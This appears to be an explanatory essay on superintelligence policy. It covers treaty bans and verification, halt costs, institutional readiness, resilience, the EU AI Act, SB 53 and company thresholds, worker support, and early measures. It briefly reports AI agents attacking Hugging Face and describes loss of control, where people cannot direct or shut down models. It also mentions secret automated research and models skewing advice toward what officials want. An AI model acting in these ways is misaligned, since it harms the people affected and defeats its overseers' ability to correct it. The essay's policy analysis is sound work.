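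*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that if companies became very good at resisting hackers and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies could well become that good, since AI that finds security flaws can help defenders too. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy a model if a copy exists elsewhere.

The two plans are more alike than their supporters' arguments suggest. Scher and colleagues would also let countries disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed, and Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The plans differ mainly on whether countries would agree to the limits first.

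### Cheating

Critics of a ban doubt that anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and that AI chips have many other uses. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Nuclear inspectors already watch sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras.

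How serious the problem is depends on how large a secret project would have to be. At full speed, 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues admit that smaller clusters may be quite difficult to find, so someone could probably break the limit without being caught. But the result would be roughly a 2025 model, not a superintelligence. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times as much computing, training it in the same four months would take 100,000 chips, and a data centre of that size is easy to find. With threefold yearly progress, the computing needed would fall by a factor of a thousand in a little over six years, removing this margin. Verification therefore looks feasible at first and gets steadily harder, which is an argument for starting early and against relying on it for decades.

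Detecting violations also doesn't help unless countries want to keep the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Several company leaders say they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports that Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, would support a pause on similar terms.

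If companies and countries would all rather stop together than race, they need only assurance that the others have stopped, and good inspections can provide it. But if one would prefer to race while everyone else stops, inspections can only reveal the cheating, and someone has to punish it. Whether leaders would prefer to stop or race depends largely on what they believe about alignment. A leader who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by building it first. One who thinks, as Trump told the United Nations, that whoever wins superintelligence wins has a strong reason to cheat. A treaty will probably become possible only if rival governments come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

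### What a halt would cost

A long halt would delay any benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, but argue that people would keep today's models and could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as finding drugs. Their argument is weaker if the largest benefits require general ability, as the advances Amodei hopes for in biology do.

A rough calculation shows how the case for a halt depends on the size of those gains. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a halt that removed the whole risk would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 13 years. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of them, the limit would be about 53 years. With a 1% risk, both limits are ten times shorter.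 The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour a much longer halt. It also assumes that a halt would make superintelligence safe, which nobody can guarantee.

A ban could also concentrate power. Under the draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over the world's largest AI projects, and governments would monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, one company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, and one to ten people could then control the most powerful technology in history.

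This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It doesn't persuade people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think no such system is coming, because in their view the treaty would create a dangerous concentration of power to prevent one that isn't going to happen. Several of the draft's safeguards should still appeal to both sides. For example, the coalition would have to limit inspectors' access to private data and could exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

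### What the public wants

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would stay in place until the public strongly supported lifting it. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. According to a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), about 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until someone has proved it safe, and only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

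The 5% may understate support for fast development, because if the pollster used those words, people who like fast development but also want some rules had little reason to choose that answer. The 64% is better evidence that most Americans want caution, although it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a ban. Neither figure shows how many would still support a halt if it lasted for decades, let foreign inspectors into American data centres or delayed a cure for a disease they had. A poll that mentioned those drawbacks and the risk of extinction would be a much better guide to whether a ban could survive an election.

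## Preparing governments and other institutions for its arrival

The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, a little over three years later. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would grow about 2,000-fold in that much time. Assuming no growth in investment, they estimate fourfold growth a year, which would still amount to more than 90-fold over the same period.

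That is a large change, though it doesn't make AI 2,000 times as capable. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science and law. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. The time it took to pass the AI Act is enough for between half and two thirds of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

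The delay affected what the Act covers. The European Commission wrote its proposal mainly around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and said little about general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the process, and lawmakers had to add rules for such models to a half-finished law.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion eight days after senators introduced it. But old computer systems limited how the aid could be distributed. Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits partly because many states' systems couldn't calculate a share of each person's former wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work.

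Some institutions also move at a fixed pace. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. There may be no single arrival to prepare for, since Genewein and colleagues think AI could bring a series of large changes. If a ministry took five years to reorganise around human-level AI, that AI might be several generations out of date by the time it finished.

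### Which problems could wait

One reply is that governments only need to prepare by working on alignment, because other preparations would be wasted if superintelligence had the wrong goals, and if it had the right ones, it could solve the remaining problems better than people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, there is little point in hiring more people to look for them by hand. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But in their argument, a problem can safely wait only if it meets several conditions:

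1. It arises after there is AI good enough to solve it.
2. The best solutions are still available by then.
3. The people in charge can use the AI's help, and are willing to.

An attempt to seize power might not meet the first condition. A small group in a government or an AI company could use systems well short of superintelligence to take control of a country. A superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old balance of power. This is the strongest argument for starting work early, because it holds even if AI never far surpasses people.

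Many solutions fail the second condition because they are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge during a fast takeoff may already have their jobs when it starts. Early rules can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements by about 2027. Those agreements could still determine what companies may own in space when AI makes it worth owning.

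Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China could each promise that, if it succeeds first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting everything.

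Whether the two countries could agree depends on how confident each is of winning. Suppose the value each places on a share is proportional to the share's square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A country that gives itself a 50% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 25%, so two such countries could easily strike a deal. If each gives itself an 80% chance, each will demand at least 64%, which adds up to at least 128%. Overconfident leaders could therefore fail to reach a deal even while either side could still win. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible.

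The third condition concerns ordinary bureaucracy. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. A government in that position could be unable to use excellent advice even when it is available.

Early preparation may also address the wrong problem. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to aggressive safety laws, but not to laws about harms that AI already causes. Britain had a similar problem in 2020, when the government's detailed plan for pandemic influenza was of limited use against a coronavirus. But Oxford researchers who had been working on a vaccine for a related virus could adapt their method within weeks. If AI is similar, governments should spend less on detailed rules for systems nobody has seen, and more on people who understand AI and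 on the legal power to inspect it.

### Whether resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. They don't think experts will ever agree on the risks, and they reject setting policy by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, because estimates of that probability differ by orders of magnitude. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they ask governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

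Most of the policies they list pass this test, including a free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, and protection for whistleblowers. The main exception is wide access to powerful models. That could be dangerous if their view of superintelligence is wrong, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws faster than any person can. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, who knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid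 those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They would likewise defend against biological attacks by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

Resilience of this kind depends on having time to make repairs, and that time may be short. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic reports that patching them became the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this is a reason to spend more on patching. But even with a sensible plan, a hospital that takes a year to replace its software will fall further behind if AI's ability to find flaws doubles every few months.

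Resilience also assumes that somebody is still free to respond. A society can recover from a cyberattack and learn from it, but not in the same way from a successful coup. Changing course is also difficult. A government that regrets allowing open models can ban new ones, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies organise themselves.

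They also explain why governments have done so little for resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of these, whereas restricting a few companies takes only an order from the president. If they are right, resilience is a good policy that the United States may be unable to carry out. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could reasonably doubt that resilience will be in place in time.

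The two sides agree on many of the first steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to understand AI better and anticipate problems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these measures would be enough.

### What existing rules cover

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. Developers of such models who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess four kinds of danger. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as something that can make a model riskier.

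California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only inside the company. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

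None of these rules sets a threshold at human-level AI or superintelligence, and companies can largely choose their own thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company whose AI had taken over all its research wouldn't have to disclose this unless it thought such an incident might follow.

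*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) concludes that the first transparency laws don't focus on signs that AI research is becoming automated. Governments learn about this automation mostly from what companies choose to publish. The report draws on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff, who disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was but broadly agreed that it was possible and could happen in secret. Quarterly reports would also be slow. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so California would receive about three summaries in between.

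The companies' own thresholds are more specific. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates self-improvement as "critical" if AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, AI crosses the highest research threshold if it brings as much progress in one year as two average years did between 2018 and 2024. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's.

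METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is very close to the lower threshold. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, because METR used a different measure and a later baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. But when the pace is this close to a threshold, the company's choice of baseline can determine whether it has to act.

Someone also has to apply a threshold. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team's job was to judge whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and to design ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson responded on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to OpenAI, research leaders for cybersecurity,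 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that senior staff in charge of separate subjects now do the work. Splitting it up may let people who know each subject better assess its risks. It could also make it harder to notice a danger that spans subjects, such as a model that is good at hacking and also runs most of the company's research. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. A law could require each company to name one person with the authority to stop a project, and to report when that person is replaced.

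### Help for workers when work no longer pays

Most help for displaced workers assumes that they will work again, which is sensible while AI replaces some jobs and leaves others. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan predicts that the role of human labour will change "yet mostly stay the same". If human labour instead lost nearly all its market value, many of the usual measures would fail.

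| Measure | What it needs | If human labour has almost no market value |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | A past wage and a future job | Runs out before anyone finds work |
| Retraining | An occupation that still pays | Prepares people for jobs they can't live on |
| Wage subsidy | A wage to add to | Shrinks along with the wage |
| Payments to everyone | Public revenue | Works if the revenue comes from capital |
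| Taxes on capital | Owners who can't move it out of reach | Works, and can raise more than before |
| Shared ownership | Shares acquired early enough | Works for people who hold them |

Public revenue is the first problem. Suppose a government raises 30% of national income in tax, half of it from wages. If wages are half of national income, the average tax on them is 30%. If wages fall to a tenth of national income, the government would have to tax them at 150% to raise the same share of national income from them. A 30% tax on all income, including profits and rent, would still work. Growth would also help, because in an economy five times as large, 6% of national income would pay for everything that 30% pays for now.

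Taxes on AI companies could be hard to collect, because a company can move its profits or its next data centre to a country with lower taxes. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large companies, which shows that governments can cooperate on this, though the United States later won exemptions for its own firms. National taxes also don't raise money for people in other countries. More than a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, and if AI running in a Texas data centre replaced them, their government couldn't tax that data centre.

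MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if labour's share of income shrinks, most of the gains from growth will go to people who own capital and land, and that ownership is already much more concentrated than income. Shared ownership would spread these gains more widely. Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. If it paid out 3% a year, each person would receive about $10,000 each year. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies, chipmakers and power stations could make such payments, and its value would grow as those companies replaced workers.

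This is one of the solutions that could get much harder with time. A government that buys shares before investors expect superintelligence pays far less than one that waits until wages collapse. But if the sceptics are right, it may have bought at the top of a bubble. Buying a broad mix of companies would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the payment if most of the gains went to a few AI firms.

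Anthropic writes that it is hard to predict what the economy would look like if human labour stopped being competitive. A government doesn't have to predict it if a law responds automatically, such as one that taxes capital and distributes half of any fall in labour's share of income below 45%. This law would pay nothing in the United States today, where labour's share is still above 45%, and almost nothing in future if Narayanan is right. If the share fell to 25%, it would distribute 10% of national income, or around $9,000 a person in an economy the size of today's.

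Owners of capital would have a strong reason to push to repeal a yearly payment once it became expensive, and people without jobs couldn't strike to defend it. Shares that people own themselves would probably be harder to take away, because property usually has stronger legal protection than a benefit. Neither would give people much control over how AI companies behave unless the shares came with votes.

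### Measures that could start now

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded in August with 23 preparatory measures. It chose measures that would cost little or bring other benefits even if automated research never became dangerous, and that wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

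Several proposals aim to give governments better information. IFP wants Congress to require companies to explain how they manage the risks of automated research and to protect employees who report problems. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That is modest compared with the funding the start-up Recursive Superintelligence announced in May, which was nearly eight times as much.

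A useful report on internal AI use would contain figures that outsiders can compare over time. It could give the share of research computing that AI directs without a person's approval, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. Companies will want to keep some of this from rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. Officials could see the full figures in confidence, and an independent auditor could publish a summary.

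Genewein and colleagues call tracking such indicators a relatively modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits. But it is hard to know what to conclude from them. When change comes in small steps, it may never feel like time to act, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. Whether that point has been reached depends on how the work is measured. Anthropic passed it before May 2026 if measured by the share of code that AI writes, but its staff were still choosing what to research. A trigger based on how fast models improve would be harder for a company to pass by accident.

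Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not settle the argument, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how research works. That is another reason to choose the threshold early. IFP reasonably hopes that concrete thresholds will make compromise easier, since someone who is sure that AI research will never speed up tenfold loses nothing by agreeing to strict rules that apply only if it does.

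Officials will need AI themselves to keep up. They could use it to check claims in a company's report or to forecast the effects of a rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change their purchasing rules and train staff before a crisis. One danger is that a regulator would be asking a company's model how to regulate that company. Another is that a model's answers would be skewed towards what ministers want to hear, which would be worse than having no model. Using models from several rival companies would help, as would keeping a record of each model's forecasts so that officials know how far to trust it.

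Governments also have to decide whom these systems obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that is instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the president, and then receives an order that may be unconstitutional. A human official in that position can refuse or resign, and enough refusals can stop an illegal order. If AI does the official's work, someone has to decide in advance when it should refuse, and it would be much better to do this before a president wants a particular answer.

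American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to decide whether to do so during a panic. This happened four times in March 2020. IFP proposes a similar rule for AI, also set in advance. If a company's automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Companies would find this easier to accept than a pause because they could keep earning money.

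The proposal suits the fast view better than the build-up view. Moving chips from research to customers reduces the danger if it comes from AI improving itself. But if superintelligence can arise from very many copies of existing systems, the move supplies more copies, and the government would need a second threshold for how many AI workers one company may direct.

Unlike share prices, an AI company's research pace isn't public, so a rule that automatically pauses research can't work until reliable reporting exists. The rule would also need clear conditions for ending the pause, just as stock exchanges reopen after 15 minutes. Otherwise, a company would have a strong reason to deny ever crossing the threshold.
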